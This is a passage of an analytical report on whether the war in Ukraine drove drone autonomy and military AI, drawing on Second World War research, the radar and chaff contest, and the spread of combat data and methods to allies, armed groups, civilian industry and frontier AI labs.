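The earlier fighting in Donbas is evidence against the idea that jamming, even over several years, produces autonomy on its own. From 2014, international monitors there repeatedly reported that someone was jamming their drones, and Ukrainians had good reason to worry about Russian electronic warfare throughout the eight-year conflict. Private Ukrainian companies did begin making high-altitude reconnaissance drones during this period, according to CSIS, but no cheap terminal guidance came into wide use. Compared with the full-scale war that followed, fewer people were dying, both sides used far fewer drones, and the chips and vision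 models of 2016 were worse and more expensive. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences held autonomy back.

### Chips, money, engineers and soldiers

*Cheaper chips* made the autonomy possible and best explain its timing. A Ukrainian engineer in 2015 could not have bought a $100 module that recognized trucks in live video. But chips went on sale everywhere at about the same price, so they can't explain why Ukraine and Russia put guidance on tens of thousands of attack drones while richer armies at peace did not.

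*Money* is part of that, but results depend heavily on how a government spends it, as two American programs show. Replicator had about $1 billion and delivered hundreds of systems by mid-2025. For the first Gauntlet, the Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The second program got far more drones per dollar because it bought simple ones and accepted unfamiliar suppliers. The Pentagon chose that approach in 2025, before the Iran war, so that war can't explain the difference, though Ukraine's example may.

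The first Gauntlet also allows a rare comparison between companies with and without combat experience, because all of them flew the same missions for the same buyer. Of the more than two dozen that took part, those with strong Ukrainian ties came first, second and sixth. Combat experience didn't guarantee success, since General Cherry, a Ukrainian drone maker, won no order. The result is weak evidence that combat feedback helps. Energetic companies may be more likely both to go to Ukraine and to win contests, and Skycutter's partner had experience making about 123,000 drones a month, an advantage that money and scale can buy. The judges scored whole drones, so a high place may reflect a good motor more than good software.

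*Mobilized engineers* are harder to separate from combat. The war drew thousands of skilled civilians into weapons work, including Respeecher's audio specialists, and they might have made fast progress on any problem with any data. ZIR trained its recognition model on open-source data. Some of those images may well come from the war, but the company didn't need privileged access to the front to get started. Comparing models that the same team trains with and without the latest combat footage would separate the effect of the engineers from that of combat data.

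A shortage of soldiers looks like a weaker explanation for autonomy than jamming, which both sides face. The shortage did give Ukraine a strong motive. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take people out of direct combat, because Russia has so many more soldiers. But if the shortage were the main cause, Russia should have been slower to automate, and it was probably first to field a drone that selects its own targets. Both armies are short of skilled pilots, so their need for automation may differ less than their troop numbers do.

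Of the four rival explanations, chips and money are the strongest, but neither explains the pattern without the war. Most likely, cheap guidance for small attack drones was coming anyway and the war brought its large-scale use forward by some years, though the evidence is too thin to say how many. The war seems to have contributed much less to swarms and autonomous jets so far, since China and the United States were already making progress on both.

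The best remaining comparison is between brigades within Ukraine. The supply of chips and engineers and the national budget change for the whole country at once, but jamming varies along the front. If enemy pressure drives autonomy, brigades that face heavy jamming should order more guidance modules, and should do so soon after the jamming begins. If money or chips drive it, orders should rise everywhere together. The Brave1 Market records what each unit buys, and crews have been logging their flights in Mission Control since early 2026. Fiber-optic drones would complicate the analysis, because some units would respond to jamming by using those instead. Ukraine has good reasons to keep such data secret during the war, so outsiders may have to wait until it ends for an answer.

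## What do earlier wars show about wartime innovation?

The archives of the Second World War are open, so economists have been able to follow its inventions for decades after it ended. But war brings money and urgency as well as feedback from combat, and a country can have the first two without fighting. Lasting gains from wartime research or production therefore don't show that combat feedback speeds anything up.

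### What research contracts left behind

In June 1940, a year and a half before the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt approved a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. It grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to do the research. The OSRD spent over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, according to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022).

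The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat matched contracts from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to patent records. This let them compare the technologies OSRD funded in the US with the same technologies abroad, and US counties that received a lot of its money with those that received little. By 1970, US patenting in those technologies was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). Counties with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65% higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

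The lasting gains took a long time to appear. Gross's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (American Economic Association, 2024) describes Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran OSRD's main radar laboratory. The county's annual patents roughly doubled towards the end of the war, fell back to their prewar level and only then began a long rise. Anyone checking soon after the war would have concluded that the effect was over. If Ukraine follows the same path, it is too early to measure most of the war's lasting effects on innovation there.

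The contracts went mostly to places that were already inventive. Gross and Sampat allow for this by comparing changes instead of levels, and Gross says these places weren't pulling ahead before the war. Cold War spending could also explain the later growth, but Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation* (2022) reports preliminary evidence against this. The local effects don't seem to depend on how much government-funded patenting followed. The comparison with Britain and France is weaker, since the war damaged both countries far more than the US.

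War also held some inventions back. At the height of World War II, the US government kept more than half of the patents in fields such as radar and cryptography secret, and 90% in some fields. Gross found that this secrecy stopped companies from selling their inventions and made it harder for others to build on them.

### Which part came from combat?

OSRD's penicillin program shows how much money and urgency can achieve when no enemy is working to counter the technology. The hardest problem was growing enough mold. Monthly US output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough to treat 650,000 people at about a million units each. The price of one patient's treatment fell from about $200 to under $10. Doctors tested the drug on wounded soldiers and on thousands of hospital patients.

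Radar depended more on work at the front. MIT's laboratory sent staff to bases and battlefields, where they worked out how to use the equipment and fixed its problems. But combat feedback was unreliable without experts present. Gross and Sampat report that military testers often misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from them, so OSRD began sending scientists along.

The laboratory's most important component, the cavity magnetron, did not come from combat feedback. John Randall and Harry Boot built the first one, a powerful source of short radio waves, in Birmingham in February 1940, months before Germany began its main bombing campaign against British cities. Britain gave the device to the US that autumn. The British navy was paying for Randall and Boot's work, so the war still provided the money and the motive.

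The OSRD studies are therefore good evidence that a huge wartime research program can change where and what a country invents, but they don't isolate the effect of combat. Comparing OSRD devices that reached the front early with similar ones that didn't could help do that. The size of the research program's effect also may not carry over to today. In 1940 the US government paid for little outside research except in agriculture, whereas a government that funds drone software now is joining a field in which private companies already spend heavily.

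### What factories learned and then stopped making

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that the war made American manufacturing less productive and that most of what factories learned was of little use afterwards.

His measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and extra hours of work can't explain:

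productivity growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth) − (0.7 × labor growth)

By this measure, manufacturing productivity rose by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.4% a year until 1948, when it was about 9% below its 1941 level. Field's *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) gives a steeper fall of 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. That figure is less certain, because the government controlled prices and about 40% of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price.

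The finding seems to contradict the well-documented fact that weapons became cheaper to build as factories gained experience. Field uses two American bombers, the B-24 and the B-29, to explain how both can be true. A factory gets steadily better at building the B-24, then stops, replaces its tools and starts on the B-29 at a much higher cost per plane. That cost falls too, but the average B-29 still cost about three times as much as the average B-24. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, productivity was unchanged, but if it was worth only two, productivity had fallen by a third, even though every factory had been getting better at building its current model.

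The size of the decline depends partly on whether one counts factories that the government built for the war. Including them raises Field's estimate of manufacturing capital by 8% in 1941 and 32% in 1948. Leaving them out of both years would lower capital growth by about 2.9 percentage points a year and shrink the productivity decline from 1.4% a year to about 0.5%. That is still poor compared with the 1930s. Field acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

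Field's findings and those of Gross and Sampat can both be right, because a country can invent a lot while its factories run inefficiently. Field's work is a reason to ask how much of what is learned in Ukraine applies to only one product. A company that has become very good at winding fiber-optic spools will lose most of that advantage if armies stop buying them, but a team that can retrain a small vision model in days can use that skill on other products. American factories stopped making most of their wartime goods in or soon after 1945, but armies will probably keep buying drones after this war, so less of the learning should go to waste.

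### Does defense research help the rest of the economy?

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, studied industries in many OECD countries, and individual firms in France, to find out whether government research funding, especially for defense, replaces private research or encourages more of it.

Moretti and colleagues found that 10% more government-funded research led to roughly 5% more private research, and that the extra research raised productivity somewhat. Governments may give money to industries that are already growing, which could make a simple comparison between industries misleading. The study therefore predicted each industry's defense research money from the national total and the industry's usual share. If a country raises its defense research budget after an attack, for example, aerospace gets far more of the increase than food processing,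 largely regardless of how either industry is doing that year.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) finds little evidence that defense research brings lasting productivity gains. It classifies every major change in research budgets at five US agencies since the Second World War and tracks the economy for up to 15 years after each one. Private research rose after increases in defense research funding, but only temporarily. By contrast, a 1% increase in the stock of government civilian research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%.

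The results may differ partly because an industry with a new defense contract can hire engineers away from other industries. A study of industries would then record a gain that partly disappears in national figures. Fieldhouse and Mertens also note that much military research is secret and that defense money goes mainly to developing products, not to basic science. They describe their defense estimates as very imprecise, so the true effect could be well above zero. It could also take longer than 15 years to appear.

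Most of the research both studies examined took place away from any battlefield. If defense spending brings wider benefits, a country can get them in peacetime. Neither study can show whether research produces more per dollar when its results are tested against a real enemy.

### The strips that both sides hid

In the contest between German radar and British bombers, the enemy's reactions clearly shaped the technology. From July 1940, Germany built a belt of radar stations known to the Allies as the Kammhuber Line. Each station covered one box of sky and guided a night fighter towards a bomber. This worked well while British bombers crossed the line one by one. In May 1942, Britain sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne in a dense stream, which overwhelmed the few boxes it passed through. Germany responded by linking its radars to track the stream, and more of its fighters began to carry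 radar. British losses were "barely sustainable", according to an RAF history.

Britain already had another countermeasure, clouds of metal strips that could hide real aircraft among false echoes. A strip reflects a radar's signal strongly when it is half as long as the radar's wavelength. Germany's Würzburg radar had a wavelength of about 54 cm, so the strips needed to be 27 cm long. One packet of the later American version could look as large as a B-17 bomber on radar, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023).

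British tests in 1942 showed that the strips, code-named "Window", worked. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that the air force then waited more than a year to use them because it feared Germany would copy them and blind British radar. Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)* adds that Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned of a new bombing campaign against British cities.

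Germany was hiding the same invention. *Düppel considerations*, a specialist history, says that the Germans had been testing it since 1941. Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, kept the test results secret and banned the invention's use, according to IEEE AESS's *History Column Chaff*. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* notes that both sides held back because neither was sure the other knew about it. Göring's secrecy probably also made it harder for German engineers to prepare a defense.

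Holding back a weapon can make sense even if it works. Suppose Window would save 25 bombers a week for five weeks before Germany adapted, or 125 in all. If German copies would then do Britain as much harm as losing 20 bombers a week for ten weeks, the total harm would equal 200 lost bombers, and Britain should wait. If the German bomber force shrank until it could do only a quarter of that harm with the copies, the total would drop to 50, and Britain should use Window even though it worked no better than before.

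By July 1943, the Allies were gaining control of the air, and Britain had newer radars with much shorter wavelengths. Winston Churchill approved Window, and British bombers first dropped it over Hamburg on July 24. British records of the four big raids on the city show that its effect faded quickly.

| Night (1943) | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
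| July 27 | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| July 29 | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| August 2 | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

The loss rate had been 4.7% during the campaign against the Ruhr in the preceding months, so most of the improvement was gone in nine days. A violent storm caused some of the losses on August 2, but losses had already more than doubled before the storm. The raids killed more than 34,000 people in Hamburg.

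Germany's fastest response was a new tactic in which day fighters without radar attacked bombers they could see against searchlights and fires. A German pilot, Hajo Herrmann, had tried this over Cologne three weeks before Hamburg, so the Germans only had to expand it. The better technical answer was the SN-2, an airborne radar with a wavelength of over 3 m. Strips cut to jam the Würzburg hardly affected it, and it came into wide use over the following winter. On March 30, 1944, German fighters and guns brought down 95 of the 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg, or 12%. Britain could jam the SN-2 effectively only after a German crew landed at a British airfield by mistake in July 1944, giving the British a working set.

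As in Ukraine, the new tactic took days and the new equipment took months. German bombers were dropping their own strips by the end of 1943, as Lindemann had predicted, but Germany no longer had enough bombers to repeat its earlier campaign against British cities.

Combat can speed up invention and still delay its use, because the sooner an enemy can copy or counter an invention, the stronger the case for saving it for a decisive moment. Outsiders who date innovations by their first use in battle would place Window in July 1943, at least a year after it worked, and would miss any invention that an army kept hidden until the war ended.

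### Learning the wrong thing quickly

Armies can also learn the wrong lessons quickly. Stephen Rosen, an American political scientist, argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that armies learn in wartime by comparing their results with a measure of success. If the measure tracks progress toward victory, reports from the front help commanders correct mistakes, but if it doesn't, commanders can receive good news while losing. They then have to redefine success, collect different information and build different forces, and the war may end before they finish.

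Rosen therefore expects wars to improve existing ways of fighting more often than they create new ones. According to Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), he thinks major change usually comes in peacetime, over decades, when senior leaders protect the careers of unconventional officers. The article examines whether he was wrong.

The British bombing campaign fits the argument about measures. Until 1941, the air force judged its accuracy mainly by crews' reports that they had hit their targets. That August, a civil servant, David Butt, compared these claims with photographs taken from the bombers. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. The following March, British bombers began using Gee, a radio navigation system, on a large scale. Engineers were already working on Gee before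 Butt's report, but his better measure of accuracy made the need for it hard to deny.

In the radar contest, both sides had a good measure of success from the start. The British knew by morning how many bombers had failed to return, and the Germans could count wrecks. This probably helps explain why both adapted so quickly. But bomber losses were a good measure only of that contest, and didn't show whether bombing was defeating Germany.

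The British did much worse on that larger question. Arthur Harris, who led the bombing campaign, tracked how much of each German city his aircraft had destroyed and expected German morale to collapse. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* concludes that Harris had "wildly overestimated" the effects of bombing beyond the physical damage. Germans were tired of the war by autumn 1943, but their behavior had largely stayed the same. Harris attacked Berlin through the winter. Bomber Command lost over 1,000 aircraft in those months, about half of them on raids against Berlin, and Germany fought on for another year.

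Window also shows that measures that are sensible for each command's own job can conflict, a difficulty Rosen's argument doesn't fully address. Bomber Command wanted to lose fewer bombers, while Fighter Command wanted to keep its radar working. The government needed a measure that covered both, but it had no easy way to weigh the lives of bomber crews over Germany against those of families in London.

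His view that war seldom creates anything really new applies less well to technology than to military organizations. The US went from a small uranium research program in 1940 to an atomic bomb in 1945, although physicists had discovered fission before the war. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, said that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that in wartime scientists had to use the knowledge they already had. Ukrainian engineers similarly used existing civilian chips and vision models.

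Rosen's theory is too easy to apply with hindsight, because after any failure a historian can find a measure of success that the losing side should have used. A prediction made in advance would be a fairer test, and Ukraine makes one possible by awarding units points for confirmed strikes. If Rosen is right, units should keep getting better at destroying whatever earns points, whether or not that helps Ukraine hold its territory.

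## How do battle-tested methods spread to other armed forces and groups?

Britain held back its radar-jamming metal strips partly because anyone who picked one up could measure it and cut another. Much of a modern drone is just as easy to copy. An engineer with a captured drone can see its motors, antenna and cable spool, and often buy the same parts from the same Chinese suppliers. CSIS reports that the two sides in Ukraine copy hardware within weeks but find encrypted software harder to copy.

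Encryption gives a drone's software only partial protection, because the drone has to decrypt its recognition model to use it. A patient engineer with access to the drone may be able to extract the model, but not the labeled images used to train it, and so can't easily retrain it when conditions change. A stolen model may be more useful for defense, because its new owner can try different camouflage on a truck until the model fails to recognize it.

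| What spreads | How it travels | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware designs | Captured drones and shared suppliers | Factories and parts |
| Software | Sales of modules, or theft | Encryption and the need for updates |
| Data | Files, or access to a server | Secrecy, labeling and age |
| Skilled people | They travel | There are few, and their own army needs them |
| Ways of organizing | Anyone can read about them | Budgets, laws and habits |

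Ways of organizing armed forces can spread slowly, even though they are hard to hide. Ukraine announced a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in February 2024. Russia announced its own that December and said in November 2025 that the branch existed, 21 months after Ukraine's announcement. By contrast, Ukrainians built a copy of a Russian fiber-optic drone in about a week.

### Who can train on Ukraine's data

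Ukraine has more control over its combat footage than over its hardware, because the footage stays on government computers. In March 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet passed a resolution that lets foreign partners train AI models on the footage. The partners don't get direct access to the sensitive databases, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, said that in return Ukraine would make faster progress on autonomous systems.

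Britain was the first foreign country to join Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian ministry's training platform, which holds more than 5 million labeled frames. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) explains that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but not the training system itself. In September the British defense ministry was still inviting up to a dozen companies to submit proposals, although some headlines gave the impression that British firms already had access. *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (YAC News, 2026), from a small activist outlet, adds that the winners would also have to wait a few weeks for Ukrainian export-control clearance. The firms can train and test models on the platform, but they can't download the footage.

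Denmark followed in November. The defense ministers signed a declaration on cooperation, and the Danish armed forces signed a separate agreement that gives them direct access to Avengers Labs, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026). Singsit (2026), in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, calls the deal a letter of intent, which sounds more tentative.

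Enabled Intelligence, a private American company, launched a dataset in June with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, according to *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026).

| Arrangement | What it permits | What Ukraine gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet resolution, March | Partners train models without direct access to the databases | A promise of faster progress on autonomy |
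| Enabled Intelligence, June | NATO and Ukrainian users train on the footage | Use of the dataset by its own developers |
| Britain, August and September | Up to 12 chosen firms train and test models inside the platform | Help from British researchers and companies, and joint projects |
| Denmark, November | The Danish armed forces train their own models | Models developed jointly for both armies |

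What Ukraine gets from these deals is less clearly defined than what its partners get. In the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the British offer is mainly access to universities, researchers and companies. The most concrete parts are two pilot projects, one on using buried fiber-optic cable to detect intruders at military bases and the other on low-power AI chips for drones. Britain had also just agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble SCALP long-range missiles. That may be worth more to Ukraine than the research, but neither government has described it as given in exchange for the data.

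The finished models could matter more than either. A ban on downloads keeps the pictures in Ukraine, but a model that leaves the platform retains much of what it learned from them. The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* promises safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports, and respect for each country's sovereignty over its data. Denariez (2026), in *Ukraine*, points to a clause in the rules of a British competition that determines who will own what machines learn from the war. If the British firm owns it all, Ukraine benefits only if the firm chooses to sell its product back.

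### How much is a frame worth?

Hours of footage are a poor measure of a dataset's value, because neighboring frames of a video are nearly identical and somebody has to label the useful ones. At 30 frames a second, Ukraine's 5 million frames would fill only about 46 hours of video, against half a million hours in Enabled Intelligence's collection. But if labeling takes 30 seconds a frame, labeling 5 million takes about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. The labels are therefore a large part of what Ukraine is sharing.

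Ukraine anonymizes the frames and releases them after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting, so the data's age also matters. Suppose a new Russian decoy works for eight weeks, the delay is four weeks and training takes two. A model trained on images of the decoy would then help a Ukrainian crew for only the last two weeks, and the delay alone would take up half of the eight. The delay matters much less to Denmark, which isn't at war and mainly needs software that can recognize Russian equipment in general. Janes (2026), a defense publication, reports that Britain was also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions", which may depend less on the latest decoy than a drone does.

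Ukraine also shares what it learns from captured weapons. In June it launched TrophyLab, which gives partners digital access to information about Russian weapons (Nordmo, 2026, *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi*). Partners can use this information to design countermeasures without capturing a missile first.

Russia has also set up a data platform. Its defense ministry says that drone developers can now train models on combat data and that more than 40 organizations have joined, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). The announcement came in October, two months after Ukraine opened Avengers Labs to its own companies (*Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою*, August). Russia may have copied the idea, but two months is a short time to build such a platform and sign up 40 organizations.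 It could have started after Ukraine's resolution in March, or earlier and on its own, since anyone who needs to retrain models on combat footage would probably think of collecting it in one place.

The number of organizations is also a poor measure of results. By late September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs, and three products developed or tested there were in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. The companies had been given access only about six weeks before, so much of the work on the three products probably came earlier.

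### Russia, Iran, China and North Korea

These four countries have helped one another during the war, but the evidence that they shared equipment is much stronger than the evidence that they shared ideas. Investigators can trace a part in a wrecked drone by the maker's name on it, but a lesson passed on at a meeting leaves no physical evidence.

| Transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shahed drones and their design, Iran to Russia | Wreckage and leaked factory documents. Iran has admitted supplying some drones |
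| Electronics and other parts, China to Russia | Parts found in wreckage, and research on supply chains |
| Soldiers, North Korea to Russia | Both governments confirmed it in April 2025 |
| Workers for a drone factory, North Korea to Russia | Ukrainian intelligence says North Korea planned to send about 12,000 |
| Help with building Shahed-type drones, Russia to North Korea | A claim by Ukraine's military intelligence chief |
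| Combat lessons, among all four | Partly documented, but what each army did with them is mostly inference |

The clearest case is the Shahed drone. Iran gave Russia a way of manufacturing it as well as the design, and the Russians learned it in stages. In August 2023 The Washington Post described leaked documents from a factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, that planned to build 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025. Russian workers would first reassemble drones that Iran had delivered in pieces, then build the airframes themselves, and finally make whole drones with little Iranian help.

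Russia then changed the drone it had received from Iran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a weeks-long cycle in which Russian forces try improvised modifications in combat, put the successful ones into standard production and drop the rest. After several years of this, Russia knows things about the drone that its Iranian designers may not. That knowledge would be useful to Iran, and Russia has reasons to share it, but those reasons don't show that it has done so.

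China's role is mostly industrial. RUSI (2025), a British defense think tank, reports that China has directed production of drone parts to Russia and away from Ukraine, and has limited or closely checked Ukraine's access to the permanent magnets used in motors. This lets Russia build more drones, but Russia learns nothing about autonomy from it. China could learn a good deal from the orders alone, since a sudden rise in demand for thermal cameras or cable shows what is working at the front.

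North Korea sent around 11,000 soldiers to Kursk from October 2024, and the survivors learned more about drones there than exercises could have taught them. In March 2025, its state media said that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. The deployment doesn't necessarily explain those tests, because North Korea was already working on attack drones before the soldiers left and had shown some in August 2024. Kempkey and colleagues are right that the four countries exchange battlefield lessons, but none of the firmly documented transfers includes software that selects targets.

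### Interceptors in the Gulf

When the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iranian Shaheds threatened American bases and Gulf countries that had expensive air defenses but few cheap ones. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Firing two at each of 100 Shaheds would cost $800 million, while firing three $3,000 interceptor drones at each would cost $900,000. Ukraine had spent years working on this problem, and it supplied interceptors and people who knew how to use them.

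The people were probably the scarcer part of the export. An interceptor is useless if nobody detects the Shahed in time, and crews have to know where to wait and how to approach. Most interceptors in Ukraine still had human pilots. Gulf states were therefore mainly buying an organized way of using cheap drones, of which AI was a small part.

Regular exports came later. On July 1, Ukraine's government approved what Fedorov called its "first transparent mechanism" for selling weapons abroad, according to Janes (2026). It is open to countries that already have an agreement under Ukraine's Drone Deal program. Export sales give Ukrainian companies money and a reason to keep improving their weapons, but they also leave fewer interceptors for Ukrainian crews.

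### Cartels and rebels

Armed groups get their methods in the same ways as armed forces, but without the agreements. Mexico's defense ministry recorded 5 drone attacks by cartels in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Better recording may explain some of the rise, but a hundredfold increase in the annual rate is far too large for it to explain fully.

In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian and Mexican officials were looking into whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. Even if they had, the training can't explain the increase in cartel drone use, which had mostly ended two years before the report. Cartels could already buy camera drones in shops, and the Islamic State had shown in Mosul in 2016 and 2017 how to drop grenades from them. Training in Ukraine may have made some cartel pilots better, but this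 evidence doesn't show that it created the threat.

There is also no good evidence that AI spread to the cartels. A volunteer could take home only skill with the controls and knowledge of how crews work together. Cartels also need terminal guidance less than armies do, because the police and soldiers they face rarely jam as heavily as Russia does. That could change if those forces bought more jammers. Cartels could easily afford guidance modules, so the main protection would be how carefully the makers choose their customers.

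Governments have also sent skilled people abroad. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported in December 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones to the Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad. His sources thought the help had played only a modest part in the victory. But 20 people could teach in weeks what Ukraine's army had taken two years to learn, and the rebels did not need any images from its database.

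### Do the methods work on another front?

How well a method works elsewhere depends on the enemy and conditions it was tuned for. Avengers Labs' footage should suit Denmark, which would face Russian vehicles in a similar climate, but it is less useful for recognizing Chinese ships in the Pacific. Range is also a problem there for drones guided by cable, because the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest and even a 50 km spool wouldn't reach halfway.

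Autonomous air defenses developed in Ukraine would need changes to work safely in the Gulf. Ukraine uses microphones to follow Shaheds across hundreds of kilometers of land, but microphones can't be installed across the sea that Iranian drones cross. Ukraine's sky is also free of civilian flights, while the Gulf has some of the world's busiest airports, so software that can safely treat nearly every aircraft as hostile over Kharkiv would be dangerous near Dubai. A Gulf buyer would have to test the software, probably retrain it, and add a reliable way to recognize airliners.

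The skill of retraining models should spread more easily than any one model, but an army that learns it still needs its own footage and someone who is allowed to act on the results.

### Do buyers copy the feedback loop?

So far, many armies have found it easier to buy drones than to adopt Ukraine's way of buying them. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* notes that American combat units have budgets for pay, operations and maintenance but not for buying weapons. An American crew that wants a different drone therefore has to persuade an office outside its unit, whereas a Ukrainian crew can spend its points on one. *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations* (2025), by the Kyiv-based KSE Institute, found that American trials and certifications had not led to large numbers of drones, because there was no steady demand.

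Britain has had a similar difficulty. Its hunter-killer drone project had Ukrainian help but could not move at Ukraine's pace. The company Applied Intuition made more than 200 test flights, then had to wait for the defense ministry to decide on more money because the government's investment plan was months late, RBC-Ukraine reports.

A newer British competition comes closer to the Ukrainian method. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) invited companies to build recognition software for drone swarms, with the models to be judged on performance instead of written proposals. Companies that pass the first stage work with soldiers on increasingly realistic data, including feedback from live exercises. The first two stages took about six weeks, from September 16 to October 30, which is reasonably fast even by Ukrainian standards. The third was not due until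 early 2027, so the companies faced a wait of at least two months.

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to unite the American military's drone efforts, will be a larger test. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo dated November 30 set a goal for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Ten months isn't slow for creating a military command, since Ukraine took four months just to appoint a commander after announcing its drone branch.

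A new command with money and authority could order a fix for every unit at once, but it could also become one more office whose approval a crew has to wait for. The Ukrainian model has a central branch and shared data, but units also make their own purchasing choices. To judge whether the Pentagon has copied this model, outsiders could ask how many days pass between a crew's report of a fault and the delivery of a changed drone, and whether the crew can switch to another maker if nothing happens. They could not learn either from the number of drones the command buys.

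## Have battlefield methods reached civilian and frontier AI?

Other armies want Ukraine's experience because they may have to face the same weapons. A company that inspects power lines has no enemy jamming its drones, so it will pay for a battlefield method only if the method also solves a peacetime problem. The table lists some likely candidates.

| Method | Case | Civilian use | What combat added |
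|---|---|---|---|
| Planning mine clearance | Palantir's work with Ukraine, 2023–24 | Government projects | The mines, more than the method |
| Finding mines in drone pictures | Safe Pro Group | On sale | Images from Ukraine, according to the company |
| Navigation without satellites | Maxar's Raptor, 2025 | Launched, adoption unclear | Proof that jamming is a serious problem |
| Jam-resistant links | Skydio's X10D | Its sister model, the X10, sells to police and utilities | A reason to fix a known weakness |
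| Inspection drones | ZALA Aero | Pipelines and fire-spotting | Possibly some recognition software |
| Recognition on small chips | Ukrainian guidance modules | Unclear | Lower prices and faster retraining |

Mine clearance is the best-documented civilian use. The Insider reports that Ukraine and Palantir worked together on demining in 2023 and 2024. Palantir specializes in combining data from many sources, which can help officials decide which land to survey first. The company sold that kind of software to governments long before the invasion, so the project is weak evidence that combat produced a new civilian method.

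Software that looks for mines in drone images is closer to the work of Ukraine's target-recognition teams. Safe Pro, an American company, says it trained its software on images from Ukraine. But demining allows fewer errors than attacking trucks. A United Nations standard from the 1990s called for removing 99.6% of mines, and software that finds 90% would leave 10 of every 100 in the ground. A deminer could use such software to choose where to start, but not to declare a field safe. The feedback that improves it also comes from people checking the ground afterwards, which they can do without being under fire.

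The war has also created civilian demand for navigation without satellites, because jamming now affects airliners. In spring 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month because of interference with satellite signals. It resumed them once the airport had a landing procedure using ground radio beacons, a technology decades older than the war. Small drones can't always rely on beacons. In March 2025 the American satellite company Maxar launched Raptor, which finds a drone's position by matching its camera picture to a 3D map. The launch shows that Maxar expects customers, but not that delivery firms use Raptor.

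It is hard to tell whether the military drones in the table influenced the civilian ones or the reverse. Civilian customers helped pay for Skydio's military drone. ZALA's civilian and military drones seem to share AI software, and improvements to it could have started with either. Showing that the Lancet helped the pipeline drones would require finding a feature that appeared in the Lancet first and later improved inspections.

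Civilian buyers also tolerate far less failure. A guidance module that succeeds three times in four can be good value for an army, but a delivery company making 100 flights a day at that rate would lose 25 drones daily, some of them over streets. A battlefield method may need years of extra work before it can be sold for civilian use, and the lasting gains in patenting after the Second World War also took years to appear. Even if a Ukrainian guidance company has already begun that work, its first civilian product could still take some time to arrive.

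### Six channels to a frontier laboratory

A laboratory that trains general-purpose models could benefit from a war through data, algorithms, hardware, people, money or demand. Some links between frontier laboratories and armed forces are well documented, but a link counts as a transfer only if something the laboratory gains through it improves a model.

| Channel | Documented link | What would complete it |
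|---|---|---|
| Data | Plans to train military versions of models on classified data | A general model that improved as a result |
| Algorithms | Ukrainian developers adapt civilian vision models | A method that went the other way |
| Hardware | Drones on both sides carry Nvidia modules | A chip feature first made for drones, then used in data centers |
| People | OpenAI engineers can work inside military commands | A technique that one of them brought back |
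| Money | Four contracts worth up to $200 million each | Research that the laboratory could not otherwise afford |
| Demand | A Pentagon platform open to up to 3 million people | A feature built for them that reached everyone else |

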